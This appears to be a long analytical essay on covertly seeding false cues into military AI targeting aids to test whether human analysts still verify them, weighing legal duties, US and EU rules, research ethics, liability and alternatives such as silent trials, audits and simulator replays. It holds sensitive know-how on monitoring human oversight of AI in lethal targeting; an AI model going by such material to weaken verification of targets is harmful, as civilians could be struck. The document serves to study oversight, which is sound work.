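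One reading of this duty counts against seeding, because Article 57 requires planners to remove doubt about a target and a tester adds a target that the force already knows is false. If a strike on that target went ahead, someone in the force would have had information that should have stopped it. Courts generally judge officers on what they knew or should have found out at the time, which might excuse the officer who approved the strike but not the tester. Seeded cues also take up analysts' time. If eight are added to 400 real nominations, about 2% of the items analysts review are tests, and on a busy day a real nomination might have needed that time.

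On the opposite reading, a force that relies on analysts to verify targets ought to know whether they actually verify them, and it can't learn this from a log of approvals. A seeded cue is not itself an attack. If the system withdraws the cue before anyone plans a strike, the test helps maintain the verification process without putting a false target into an attack plan.

The second reading seems stronger for a seeded nomination that disappears as soon as the analyst clicks "accept" or "reject", but the first seems stronger once a test reaches an allied headquarters or the officer who approves strikes. A British officer who copied a seeded nomination from a shared list could start planning an attack because of an ally's falsehood, and Britain is bound by a treaty that covers such planning. The second reading also supports testing in general more strongly than it supports live testing. If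 a simulator could provide the same information, adding the falsehood to real work would be hard to justify.

Withholding a real detection could conflict with Article 58, which requires states to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations, as far as feasible. A commander who delayed a genuine missile warning to test a crew would struggle to reconcile the delay with that duty if the missile was heading for a town.

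### US rules on weapons and fielded AI

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on the subject. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to weapon systems that cue potential targets to an operator, so it clearly covers Patriot. Whether it covers Maven is less clear, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

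The directive does not require, expressly permit or forbid tests of operators during operations. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained and must review the training periodically. After fielding a system, they must watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more testing.

One provision comes closer, requiring senior officials to confirm, before certain autonomous weapons enter service, that someone will monitor changes in "use" that could contribute to failures. The directive lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, and operators who had stopped checking would fit that description. But these officials don't have to review weapons that engage only targets selected by an operator, or supervised systems that defend bases and ships against missiles. The provision therefore probably covers neither the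 analysts' aid nor the missile battery.

Other requirements would make seeding harder. The interface must give operators "transparent feedback on system status", which is hard to reconcile with a hidden test. Changes made after initial operational testing must be tested to confirm that critical safety features still work, and adding a way to inject false cues would be such a change. Commanders must also use a system in line with its design, testing and certification. A unit could hardly improvise a seeding tool under these rules, but a programme that designed and certified one from the start might be able to justify it.

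The Pentagon's directive may soon change. The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version seems to have become public by early December.

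The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days. Its public text covers AI reliability and user training but does not mention testing whether users check the output. Some of the resulting guidance will be classified, so a rule on such tests could exist without being public.

Congress may add its own requirements. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defence secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee backed detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and final passage of the Senate rules was uncertain.

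The Pentagon may lack the staff to supervise a new kind of live test, whatever the new rules require. Its operational test office sets the standards for monitoring weapons after they are fielded. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the defence secretary cut nearly 100 of the office's civilian posts in 2025. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), though some of the dropped programmes had finished testing or been cancelled.

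### A civilian law that names automation bias

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses over-reliance on AI systems, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A targeting cell can therefore use it as a comparison, but not as legal guidance.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 of the Act is the first rule in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Companies that supply high-risk AI must enable its overseers to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, while the organisation that uses the AI must assign competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier think this division fits the psychology poorly, because both the software and the workplace contribute to the bias. The military equivalent would make Palantir responsible for warning analysts about complacency while the Army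 decided how many nominations each of them had to clear.

They also expect regulators to have trouble proving that automation bias occurred, since the right decision may be unknown. A seeded cue removes that difficulty for one decision, but the Act does not require anyone to plant errors.

Laux (2023) makes a better argument for testing in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, an earlier article on the draft Act. He argues that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and that institutions should plan for this. He distinguishes people who can influence a decision as it is made from people who review it afterwards. Military testers would fit awkwardly into both groups, because a false cue can alter the decisions they want to review.

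### When a test becomes research

Service members can't normally refuse an inspection or a training exercise, but they can refuse to take part in research. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Research on people normally needs an ethics board's approval and the participants' informed consent, although boards can waive consent for some low-risk studies.

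The purpose of a test therefore matters more than what appears on the analyst's screen:

| Test | Likely classification | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| A commander seeds cues to find out what training the office needs | Training or quality control | Not required |
| A headquarters gives 1,000 analysts one cue each to plan its own staffing | Probably quality control | Probably not required |
| Researchers seed cues in 50 randomly chosen offices and compare their real errors with those in 50 others | Research | Normally required |

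The federal rules exclude authorised operational activities in support of defence missions, and each agency decides which activities qualify, so the Pentagon has considerable freedom. If it classifies a test as research, though, its rules are stricter than most. With narrow exceptions, a federal statute forbids it to fund research on an "experimental subject" who has not consented in advance. The statute would probably cover a trial that planted false cues to measure their effect on people. Superiors may not pressure subordinates to take part, nor may they attend the sessions at which researchers recruit them.

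The first programme should test whether seeding reduces genuine errors, most convincingly through the randomised comparison in the last row. Calling this work quality control would deprive analysts of these protections when the benefits were least certain.

Ethics review would not cover everyone at risk, either. A board mainly considers harm to participants, who here risk embarrassment or a damaged career. People living near the false coordinates are not participants, and nobody can ask them for consent. A separate safety review would have to consider them, whichever label the Pentagon chose.

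### Telling analysts that some cues will be tests

General notice is the middle course between full disclosure and secrecy. Airports use it when they announce that tests happen but not when. Psychologists use a similar arrangement, called authorised deception, in which participants learn beforehand that a study will mislead them about something and agree to take part on those terms.

For quality control, general notice that false cues may appear is probably fair treatment. It isn't consent, because an analyst under orders cannot decline. In a research study, analysts would need a real choice, and the software would have to skip those who refused without revealing their names to their superiors. In an office of eight, the commander might still guess who they were. If the careless analysts refused, the measured catch rate would also be too high.

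General notice that some warnings may be tests is much less suitable for a missile battery, because it gives the crew a reason to doubt every warning. The commander could instead promise that no warning during live operations will be a test. That would rule out seeding false warnings, but the crew would never have to spend part of the minute it has to respond wondering whether a warning is a test.

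### Who answers for a death

Suppose testers plant a false cue showing a launcher and fail to withdraw it in time. An analyst accepts the target nomination without reading it, a senior officer orders a strike on the coordinates, and the strike kills a farmer. A war crime normally requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness, and an officer who honestly and reasonably believed the launcher was real had neither. US military law also has lesser offences, including negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, which could apply to the analyst or the testers.

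The analyst should answer for failing to check, but the testers and the commander who approved the programme seem more responsible for the death. They knew there was no launcher, and they designed the test expecting some analysts to fail. However, the person who released the cue may be quite junior, so the military should record before the first test which senior officer has accepted the risk. The autonomy directive requires appropriate care from those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon system, but it does not mention people who add false data to it, so it does not settle who is responsible.

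A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Additional Protocol I makes its parties responsible for all acts of their armed forces and, where appropriate, liable to pay compensation for violations. But victims might not be able to win compensation in US courts. Since a 1950 Supreme Court decision, service members have generally been unable to sue the government for injuries connected with their service. Turkish sailors sued after USS Saratoga hit their warship, Muavenet, during a drill, but in 1997 a US appeals court ruled that their case raised a political question that judges could not decide.

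Responsibility would be harder to trace if a crew dismissed a real warning as a test and people died. The testers' log would show no false cue at the time, so the crew alone would seem to be at fault. An investigator would have to examine the previous months of testing to see whether they had taught the crew to hesitate.

### Whether scores may be used to punish

US military law does not seem to prohibit the use of test scores in discipline, and dereliction of duty can include negligence. The main argument against using scores this way is that crews would learn to spot tests to avoid punishment. An analyst whose promotion depends on the score has good reason to study file names and warn colleagues when a test arrives. Scores would then rise without any improvement in checking.

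Punishing analysts for missed cues would also punish careful ones. A careful analyst who rejects 80% of wrong nominations has a 93% chance of missing at least one of 12 seeded cues in a year. Four misses in a row are more worrying, since the chance that this analyst would miss any particular four is only 1 in 625. Even so, if a thousand such analysts each received one cue a month, about 12 would miss four in a row during the year by chance.

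The opposing argument is that a commander who learns that checks are failing must act. If an analyst accepts four false targets in a row and the commander does nothing, the next target accepted may be a genuine error that leads to a strike on a family's house. The commander could not then claim to have done everything feasible to verify targets. The same applies if pooled results show that a whole office misses half of its false cues.

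This argument is convincing, but it requires the commander to protect people from bad targets, which punishment may not do. The commander could have a second analyst review the first analyst's nominations, or take the first analyst off the queue for retraining. The US military already runs separate safety and legal investigations after aircraft crashes, and safety investigators can promise witnesses that their statements will not be used to punish them. A testing programme could similarly send scores only to those responsible for training and safety, and require independent evidence for any punishment, such as weeks of logs showing that an analyst approved targets without opening the imagery.

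Analysts may still see removal from the queue as punishment, even if the commander calls it something else. Debriefings are another reason to settle the policy before the first test. Under US military law, an interviewer who suspects an analyst of dereliction must explain the right to remain silent before questioning them. An analyst who then stayed silent could not help the testers find stray copies of the false cue.

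## Shadow-mode analysis and review of real errors

A commander can avoid most of these legal and practical problems by studying how analysts work without putting anything false on their screens. The four main ways to do this need no injection path and cannot cause an escape, but all of them take staff time.

| Method | What goes in | What reviewers compare | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent aid | Live data, with the aid's output hidden from analysts | The aid's answers and the analysts' unaided ones | How well each performs alone |
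| Hidden second reader | Nominations that analysts have accepted | The analysts' decisions and a second opinion | Some of the errors that got through |
| Audit of natural errors | Past nominations, both accepted and rejected | The analysts' decisions and the best later evidence | How many real errors analysts caught |
| Openly withheld advice | A random sample of live cases | Each analyst's answer before and after seeing the advice | Unaided skill, and how advice changes decisions |

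### Running the aid silently

In shadow mode, an aid runs on live data, but the people making decisions cannot see its output. In the running example, the eight analysts would search the imagery unaided while the aid logged its nominations, and reviewers would later compare those nominations with the analysts' findings.

Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. In development it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the researchers ran it silently on 523 new cases, it scored 0.50. At the threshold they had chosen, it classed every kidney as obstructed. The score fell mainly because they had trained the model on JPEG images and many of the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images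 to JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85. The doctors never saw the predictions, so the failure could not affect any child's treatment.

A targeting aid could fail in the same way after a new satellite feed or a change in image compression. If the office ran each new version silently beside the old one, it could find such faults before the analysts had to catch them. That might prevent more bad strikes than testing the analysts, because nobody can approve a false target that the aid never nominates.

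But analysts never see a silent aid's output, so a shadow-mode test cannot show whether they would check it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial in Britain's National Health Service that hid an AI tool's results from clinicians. The researchers say this removed the risk of automation bias. Hiding the results protected the patients, but the trial therefore could not measure the bias.

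The main limit of shadow mode is that it shows how the aid and the analysts differ, but not how an analyst would respond to a convincing error, because the aid's output never appears on their screen. Suppose an analyst working alone correctly identifies a fuel truck, while the silent aid logs it as a missile launcher. The analyst evidently has the skill to recognise the truck, but might still have accepted the word "launcher" if the aid had displayed it. The effect of seeing the aid's output can be large. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, readers missed far more of the cancers that the AI tool failed to mark when they used the tool than when they worked without it. A silent trial would not have shown this effect, because it would have measured only their unaided work.

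Shadow mode is also disruptive once people depend on an aid. An office that has cut its staff because the aid finds targets quickly can't easily hide the aid's output for a month. Shadow mode therefore suits new aids and new versions better than aids already in use.

The Pentagon has considered something similar for vehicles and aircraft. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon may take a page out of Tesla's playbook*, Jaret Riddick, the Pentagon's principal director for autonomy, noted that Tesla's cars run development software in the background while another system operates the car. He imagined military platforms carrying separate AIs to monitor the main one. He was interested in whether the machine deserves trust rather than whether its crew checks it.

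Any comparison between people and an aid also has to be fair to both. Breaking Defense (2026) reports on an experimental Air Force exercise in which AI tools and human planners drew up courses of action. One tool's plans were 97% viable, but its developers had first tidied the spreadsheets and translated the written briefings into a form it could use, while the organisers had deliberately put the human planners under time pressure. A silent trial in the analysts' office should give the aid the same untidy data it would receive in normal use, and give the analysts their normal working time.

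### A hidden second reader

A second reader, either a person or another AI model, checks some of the nominations an analyst has accepted. The analyst doesn't know which ones will be checked.

*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a related workflow that a health system used between March 2020 and September 2022. Radiologists reported on urgent CT scans while an AI tool examined the same scans for brain bleeds, lung clots and neck fractures. Software then compared the two sets of results and flagged a scan if the radiologist had reported nothing, the AI had rated a finding as highly probable, and the radiologist had not opened the AI's result. An automatic email prompted a quality team to re-examine the scan.

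The AI marked 12,412 of the 111,674 scans as positive. The workflow flagged 46 of those, and the quality team confirmed that the radiologist had missed a diagnosis in 26. In the other 20, the AI was wrong. Staff documented the correction within 24 hours of the original report in 85% of cases. The workflow therefore helped patients directly, whereas a seeded cue can help only if it changes how people work later.

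The 26 cases do not include everything the radiologists missed, because the workflow excluded diagnoses that the AI also missed and cases where a radiologist opened a correct AI result and wrongly rejected it. It also excluded cases where radiologists accepted a false AI finding, the kind of mistake most seeded cues would test for.

Similar software in the analysts' office could flag any detection that nobody had opened. Checking accepted nominations requires a different model from the aid that produced them, preferably one that uses a different sensor, because an analyst who accepts a nomination has already agreed with that aid.

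Suppose this second reader objects to 80% of the wrong nominations it sees and 5% of the right ones, and that its mistakes are independent of everyone else's. In an average month, it would give these results:

| | Conscientious team | Team that approves everything unread |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations accepted | 1.6 | 8 |
| Right nominations accepted | 372 | 392 |
| Objections from the second reader | 20 | 26 |
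| Objections that prove correct | 1.3 | 6.4 |

The number of objections is nearly the same for both teams, but the number that prove correct differs. Within three months, a commander could expect about 4 confirmed errors from the conscientious team and 19 from the careless one, without planting any false cues.

However, the assumption that the two models err independently matters greatly. If the second model shares the first model's weaknesses and objects to only 20% of the wrong nominations, the careless team will show 1.6 confirmed errors a month and look careful.

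Adding more readers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI tools examined 3,902 head scans for bleeding. All five called 3,517 of the scans negative, and the researchers sent only the other 385 for further review. That review found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed and at least one tool had detected. Any bleed that all five missed would be among the 3,517 scans that got no further review.

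Someone also has to sort through the second reader's false alarms. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* reports that an AI tool disagreed with 5,289 of 25,104 X-ray reports. A radiologist reviewed all the disagreements in less than five hours, at about three seconds each, and found 47 clinically relevant misses. But nobody checked the radiologist's decisions, and a reviewer who dismisses 99% of cases has as much reason to stop looking carefully as an analyst who approves 98% of them.

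In the nearest public military example, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for operations in the Middle East, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence after the strike on the school in Minab. If Central Command records each disagreement between the AI and its staff, it could also learn which errors the staff missed. How much it learns would depend on the AI's sources, because a second model that consulted the same outdated records as the first would confirm the first model's mistakes.

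### Auditing the aid's natural errors

The aid already makes eight errors a month on its own, as many as the false cues the testers propose to add. These errors are also better test items, because analysts encounter them in ordinary work. If reviewers could find them all, there would be much less reason to add false cues.

Finding every real error is difficult, and an incomplete search distorts the measured catch rate. Suppose reviewers confirm every error that analysts rejected but discover only half of those they accepted. A team with a true catch rate of 80% will then appear to have one of 89%. If reviewers instead learn of errors only from investigations of bad strikes, the catch rate will appear to be zero, because analysts accepted every one of those nominations.

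A fair audit has to sample both the nominations that analysts reject and the ones they accept. If a conscientious team rejects about 26 nominations a month and accepts 374, reviewers could re-examine all of the rejected ones and a random 100 of the accepted ones. Over a year, they would find about 77 errors that the analysts had caught and five that the analysts had missed. Because the reviewers would see only about a quarter of the accepted nominations, those five represent roughly 19 missed errors in total, which gives a catch rate of 80%.

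With so few missed errors in the sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 93%. A year of seeded cues would give a narrower interval, about 71% to 87%. The audit would also require 126 reviews a month, nearly a third of the office's ordinary workload. But it would put no false targets in the queue, and it might catch a real error before a strike.

Reviewers should examine each case before seeing the aid's answer, or they may defer to it too. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, 30 radiologists audited a tool that a British company used to detect bleeding in the brain. They examined each original scan before looking at the earlier report and the AI's result, and nobody audited their own reports. Reviewers of target nominations could work in the same order.

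They also need better evidence than the analyst had. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes 11 chest X-rays in which an AI tool had flagged fractures that the radiologists' reports did not mention. CT scans, which show more detail, confirmed fractures in seven of them. Anyone who had taken the reports as the truth would have counted all 11 as AI errors. (The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so seven in 11 is not a general rate.)

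A disagreement can be hard to settle without better evidence. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, an AI tool's output differed from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 scans, and the expert who reviewed the differences sided with the report in all but two. The tool may have been wrong almost every time, but an expert looking at the same images can also repeat a colleague's mistake. For a target nomination, better evidence might be imagery from a later date, a second sensor or a report from the ground, though sometimes there will be none.

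Reviews of the most serious errors can be slow, as the Minab strike shows. In March 2026, Turse's *Pentagon Report* attributed the strike to a "targeting error" by the US military. An inquiry began that month and included interviews with service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In late October the Pentagon had still not published the results. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may not have checked the evidence. A useful audit would establish whether anyone opened recent imagery of the site, for hundreds of ordinary nominations as well as for disasters.

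A missile battery has fewer decisions to audit, but it may have plenty of natural errors, such as the spurious tracks that Patriot crews saw in 2003. If the system recorded every track and crew action, reviewers could see what the crew did about each false track in the time available. They could also replay the recordings to other crews in a simulator.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An office can also openly delay the aid's advice. For a random sample of cases, the analyst sees the imagery and makes a decision first. The software then shows the aid's answer and lets the analyst change their mind, much as the West Point experiment did with its cadets. This involves no deception, because the analyst knows the advice will follow.

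A nomination is itself advice, so if the software shows analysts only scenes that the aid has flagged, they can guess the answer. In the running example, the software could hold back the advice on 40 of the month's 400 nominations and mix in 40 similar scenes that the aid did not flag. The analysts would then have to decide for themselves whether each scene contained a target. The extra scenes would add 10% to their workload.

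Within a few months, the office would have a good estimate of the analysts' unaided skill, which it needs to distinguish a lack of skill from a lapse in checking. The extra scenes would also show whether analysts notice targets that the aid missed.

The office would learn much more slowly whether analysts give up correct answers when they see wrong advice. Only about one of the 40 nominations would be wrong in an average month, or roughly ten a year, and analysts would get some of those wrong before seeing any advice.

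The greater weakness is that openly withholding the advice forces the analyst to look at the imagery. The same analyst may never open it when the word "launcher" is already on the screen, so the method measures whether analysts can check the imagery but not whether they normally do. It may still be worth using as a safeguard, since it guarantees that one nomination in ten gets an independent judgment and gives analysts regular practice.

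A delay of a few minutes is acceptable for most nominations in a queue. The software should exempt urgent threats to friendly troops from the delay and release the advice automatically if the analyst takes too long. The method is unsuitable for a missile battery because its crew cannot wait a few minutes for advice.

### Records of opened images and time spent

Computer records are convenient because the office may already have them. Software can log whether an analyst opened the source imagery, how long it stayed open and whether the analyst consulted a second sensor.

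Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, show how hard such records are to interpret. They studied 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a health system that had introduced an AI tool for detecting lung clots. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. The researchers say this could mean the radiologists had learned when the tool was right, or that they had begun to defer to it.

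The tool also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over its alerts. Those who did so for about 8% of alerts and those who did so for 45% both agreed with 81% of the AI's positive findings. A middle group, at 26%, agreed with 91%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the tool and the 45% group was actively vetting it. That is plausible, but the two groups had the same agreement rate, and moving the cursor over an alert does not prove that the radiologist read it.

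A log entry showing that an analyst studied an image for 40 seconds is supporting evidence that a check took place, but the analyst may have checked badly, for example by looking at the wrong vehicle. A missing entry is more informative, because an analyst who accepts 50 nominations without opening any images has almost certainly not checked them, unless they saw the imagery on another system. However, if the commander starts to reward analysts for opening images, they can open every image without looking at it.

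The records are most useful alongside an audit. When reviewers find that an analyst accepted a wrong nomination, the records can help explain why. An unopened image suggests that the analyst had stopped checking, while one that the analyst opened and studied suggests a lack of skill or an unclear image.

### Monitoring fielded military systems

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already provides for some of this work. It covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, including after fielding, and requires a plan for monitoring changes in a system's design or environment. Testers are to enable timely detection of drift in the incoming data, and they must evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected system behaviour. The manual does not specify how to measure users' ability to do this, and it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test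 procedures for them mature.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports continuous validation of fielded systems and lists calibrated trust, another name for justified trust, among the areas where testing is critical. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI, comes closest to addressing lapsed checking, since it tells programmes to monitor human deskilling, error and misuse as well as system drift. An audit of natural errors would fit that instruction well.

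Most public examples concern the performance of the machine rather than that of its operators. Fiddler AI, a software company, describes its work with the US Navy on monitoring the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. It says the Navy had found it challenging to monitor and improve these models after deployment. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and measuring a drop in a model's accuracy does not show whether its operators have noticed it.

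The longest military study of users concerns the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the US Air Force added to its F-16 fighters in September 2014. When the system detects that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, it briefly takes control and flies the aircraft to safety. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes the plan for a four-year field study of how pilots' trust in the system would develop, with a large survey and visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea.

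In the first year's interviews for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), most pilots accepted the system and, in the researchers' view, trusted it appropriately. Their trust rested partly on its record of saving lives and partly on a healthy scepticism, and they tended to attribute faults to the hardware. According to Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, pilots had initially disliked the idea of a system that could take over their aircraft.

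The researchers learned this without planting any failures. They also found that a display cue that lets pilots anticipate when the system will activate could change how they fly, so even a truthful signal can alter the behaviour that researchers want to observe.

Auto-GCAS is a poor model for the analysts' office in one respect, because it acts without waiting for the pilot to accept a recommendation. The interviews also recorded pilots' own accounts of their trust. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people were usually confident in code whose defect they had missed, so an audit would need to support an analyst's account of their own checking.

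Wang (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight-test data, collected from an optionally piloted aircraft between 2021 and 2023, to trace how trust changed over time. A military could combine such records with interviews, questioning analysts soon after an audit finds a natural error and comparing their recollections with the log. The interviewer would know that the aid had been wrong, as with a deliberate false cue, without anyone having to create the error.

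## Simulator refreshers and onboard training modes

In a simulator, testers can create as many errors as they like and know the right response to each, whereas reviewers doing an audit have to wait for the aid to make mistakes and may struggle to confirm them. Testers can also include errors too dangerous to show live, because nothing on the simulator's screen can lead to a strike.

A missed threat is the clearest example, because a crew can safely overlook an imaginary missile. Testers can also make the aid fail repeatedly. For example, they could simulate a bad software update that makes the aid label every fuel truck in a district as a launcher, show an analyst five such nominations in a row, and count how many the analyst accepts before starting to doubt the aid. They could give a missile crew a false track in automatic mode, with no interceptors connected, and see whether the crew stops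 the system from firing. Bahner and colleagues found that such failures can also reduce complacency about the function that failed.

### Replaying a crew's own watch

A refresher doesn't need an elaborate simulator. Once a quarter, each of the eight analysts in the running example could stay two hours after a watch and work through 40 recorded cases from the office's recent work, including ten that testers have altered.

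The office copies the recorded nominations, with their imagery, reports and history, to a separate machine that has no connection to weapons, the live queue or any outside network. Testers might then invent three launchers, mislabel three trucks, shift two sets of coordinates and delete the aid's marks from two scenes that contain real targets. They don't alter the imagery. They also include a few scenes in which the aid was right to mark nothing, because otherwise an unmarked scene would reveal the test.

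The altered cases should range from easy to hard, because a proficiency test can separate strong from weak performers only if its items vary in difficulty (*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*).

Because the analysts know they are being tested, every screen can carry a training banner without revealing which cases are false. Afterwards the testers review the altered cases with each analyst and erase the copies, since a doctored recording left in an archive could mislead someone months later.

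Analysts may remember a recent recording. An analyst who saw a bus on Tuesday will not believe a label on Wednesday that calls it a launcher, and rejecting the label would then show that the analyst remembered the bus rather than checked the image. To prevent this, two crews could swap recordings, or the testers could wait a few months before replaying one.

Waiting is better in one respect, because testers can then compare each analyst's decisions in the replay with those the analyst made on watch. If an audit has found a real error that the analyst accepted, testers can include it unaltered in the replay. An analyst who now rejects the error evidently has the skill to do so.

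The US Navy has used recordings of real encounters to train and assess sonar operators. An account from the Naval Submarine League describes a library of recorded submarine encounters, with documents that give the true answers, and a survey that measured operators' proficiency against an absolute standard. NAVSEA, the Navy's sea systems command, describes a classroom trainer that runs the ships' own sonar software and uses both simulated targets and recorded sensor data. These are precedents for replaying real data, but altering what a decision aid reports about the data would go a step further.

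### Training modes in ships and aircraft

Some operational equipment can simulate threats itself. Kongsberg's *PROTEUS Passive Sonar Simulator* feeds computer-generated target sounds into a vessel's sonar at the point where the signal leaves the hydrophones (underwater microphones). Everything after that point is real, so operators practise with their own displays and analysis software. But artificial contacts make the sonar less useful for finding real ones, so this training probably suits a ship in harbour better than one on patrol.

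Several fighters have similar modes. TWZ's *Blending Live Enemies With Virtual Ones Is Transforming The Way Fighter Pilots* reports that four F-22s can fly together against simulated missile sites, and that F/A-18 Super Hornet crews can practise against synthetic targets beyond visual range. The F-35 can present simulated air and ground targets.

The Air Force Research Laboratory led a more ambitious demonstration project, SLATE, from 2015 to 2018. Its pods could mislabel a real F-16 as a Chinese J-20 on another fighter's sensors and add computer-generated J-20s around it. The final demonstration involved 18 live aircraft, four simulators and hundreds of computer-generated participants. According to TWZ, some participants dropped out of the simulation and some generated aircraft failed to appear on the data link. *Integrating the Live and Virtual Environments for Development and Training*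 (Locke, 2022) describes eight later Navy flights with SLATE, in which simulated enemies could fire back and aircraft they hit immediately received a kill notification.

Pilots in these sessions can't tell from their displays which enemies are real aircraft, but they know they are training. Covert testing on duty may use identical equipment, but the crew isn't told about the test. A commander who switched on a training mode without telling the crew would therefore be running a covert test, and would risk the kind of misunderstanding that led USS Saratoga to fire on Muavenet. To prevent this, designers could require an action by the crew before the mode can start.

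Existing modes of this kind also teach pilots to believe the display, whereas a checking test needs them to verify it. A pilot who attacks a synthetic J-20 is responding correctly. To practise checking, pilots would also need to see cues that they should reject.

Best and Rice (2018), two Australian defence specialists, doubt in *Science and Technology Enablers of Live Virtual Constructive Training* that live aircraft add enough to simulated training to justify the cost. They knew of no analysis showing that simulated threats made live training effective enough to repay the investment. They also warn about flight safety, trainees learning the wrong lessons, and the security of opening a gateway to an aircraft's sensors. Their doubts apply even more strongly to targeting analysts, who do not have to cope with high acceleration or fly in formation, so a disconnected copy of their workstation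 can reproduce nearly the whole job.

### Performance in tests and at work

The main objection to announced tests is that people try harder when they know someone is testing them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, compared how radiologists read the same images in an announced test and in ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 breast radiologists at an American hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case. The cases had fictitious names, so no patient was waiting for the result. The researchers revealed a test only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report.

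Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. The group had missed 30% of the cancers at work, but the six missed only 12% in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work, so the radiologists could see them.

Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the rarity of cancer at work, not to the radiologists' awareness of being in a study. About 1% of cases at work showed cancer during the study, compared with 50% in the laboratory. They argue that radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated at work, where the patients seemed real. The false alarm rate was 20% at work and 27% in the laboratory, as expected if radiologists were readier to report cancer there, but the difference was not statistically significant.

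Signal detection measures calculated from the published rates suggest that more than the radiologists' threshold changed. The threshold, c, fell from 0.16 at work to −0.28 in the laboratory, while d', which measures how well they told cancers from healthy cases, rose from 1.37 to 1.79. If only the threshold had moved, they would have found about 83% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 34% of healthy cases. They found 88%, with 27% false alarms. With only 50 cases of each kind, the apparent gain in d' could be chance, but it is consistent with more careful reading. The replay has the same two problems: analysts know about the test, and a quarter of the cases are altered. To keep altered cases at 2%, testers would have to hide the ten among 490 others, which is nearly ten months of an analyst's ordinary work.

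Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested the effect of observation without changing the task. They had 138 students look up computer prices in two online catalogues for 90 minutes. The students worked alone, with games and the internet available. After about 45 minutes, an experimenter came in and watched for five minutes.

| | Before the visit | While watched | After the visit |
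|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |

Being watched also made students' results reflect their knowledge more and their effort less. Scores on a test of relevant knowledge correlated at 0.50 with performance during the visit, but only at 0.33 before it and 0.25 after it. The share of time spent on the task predicted performance less well during the visit, because almost everyone was trying. Students rewarded with course points or a little money may slack more readily than soldiers, but checking nominations from a reliable aid is also repetitive work that nobody usually watches.

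Organisations can also change their behaviour when they know they are being tested. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* cites anecdotes of laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate their instruments for samples they know are tests. An office commander might similarly rest analysts before a quarterly replay.

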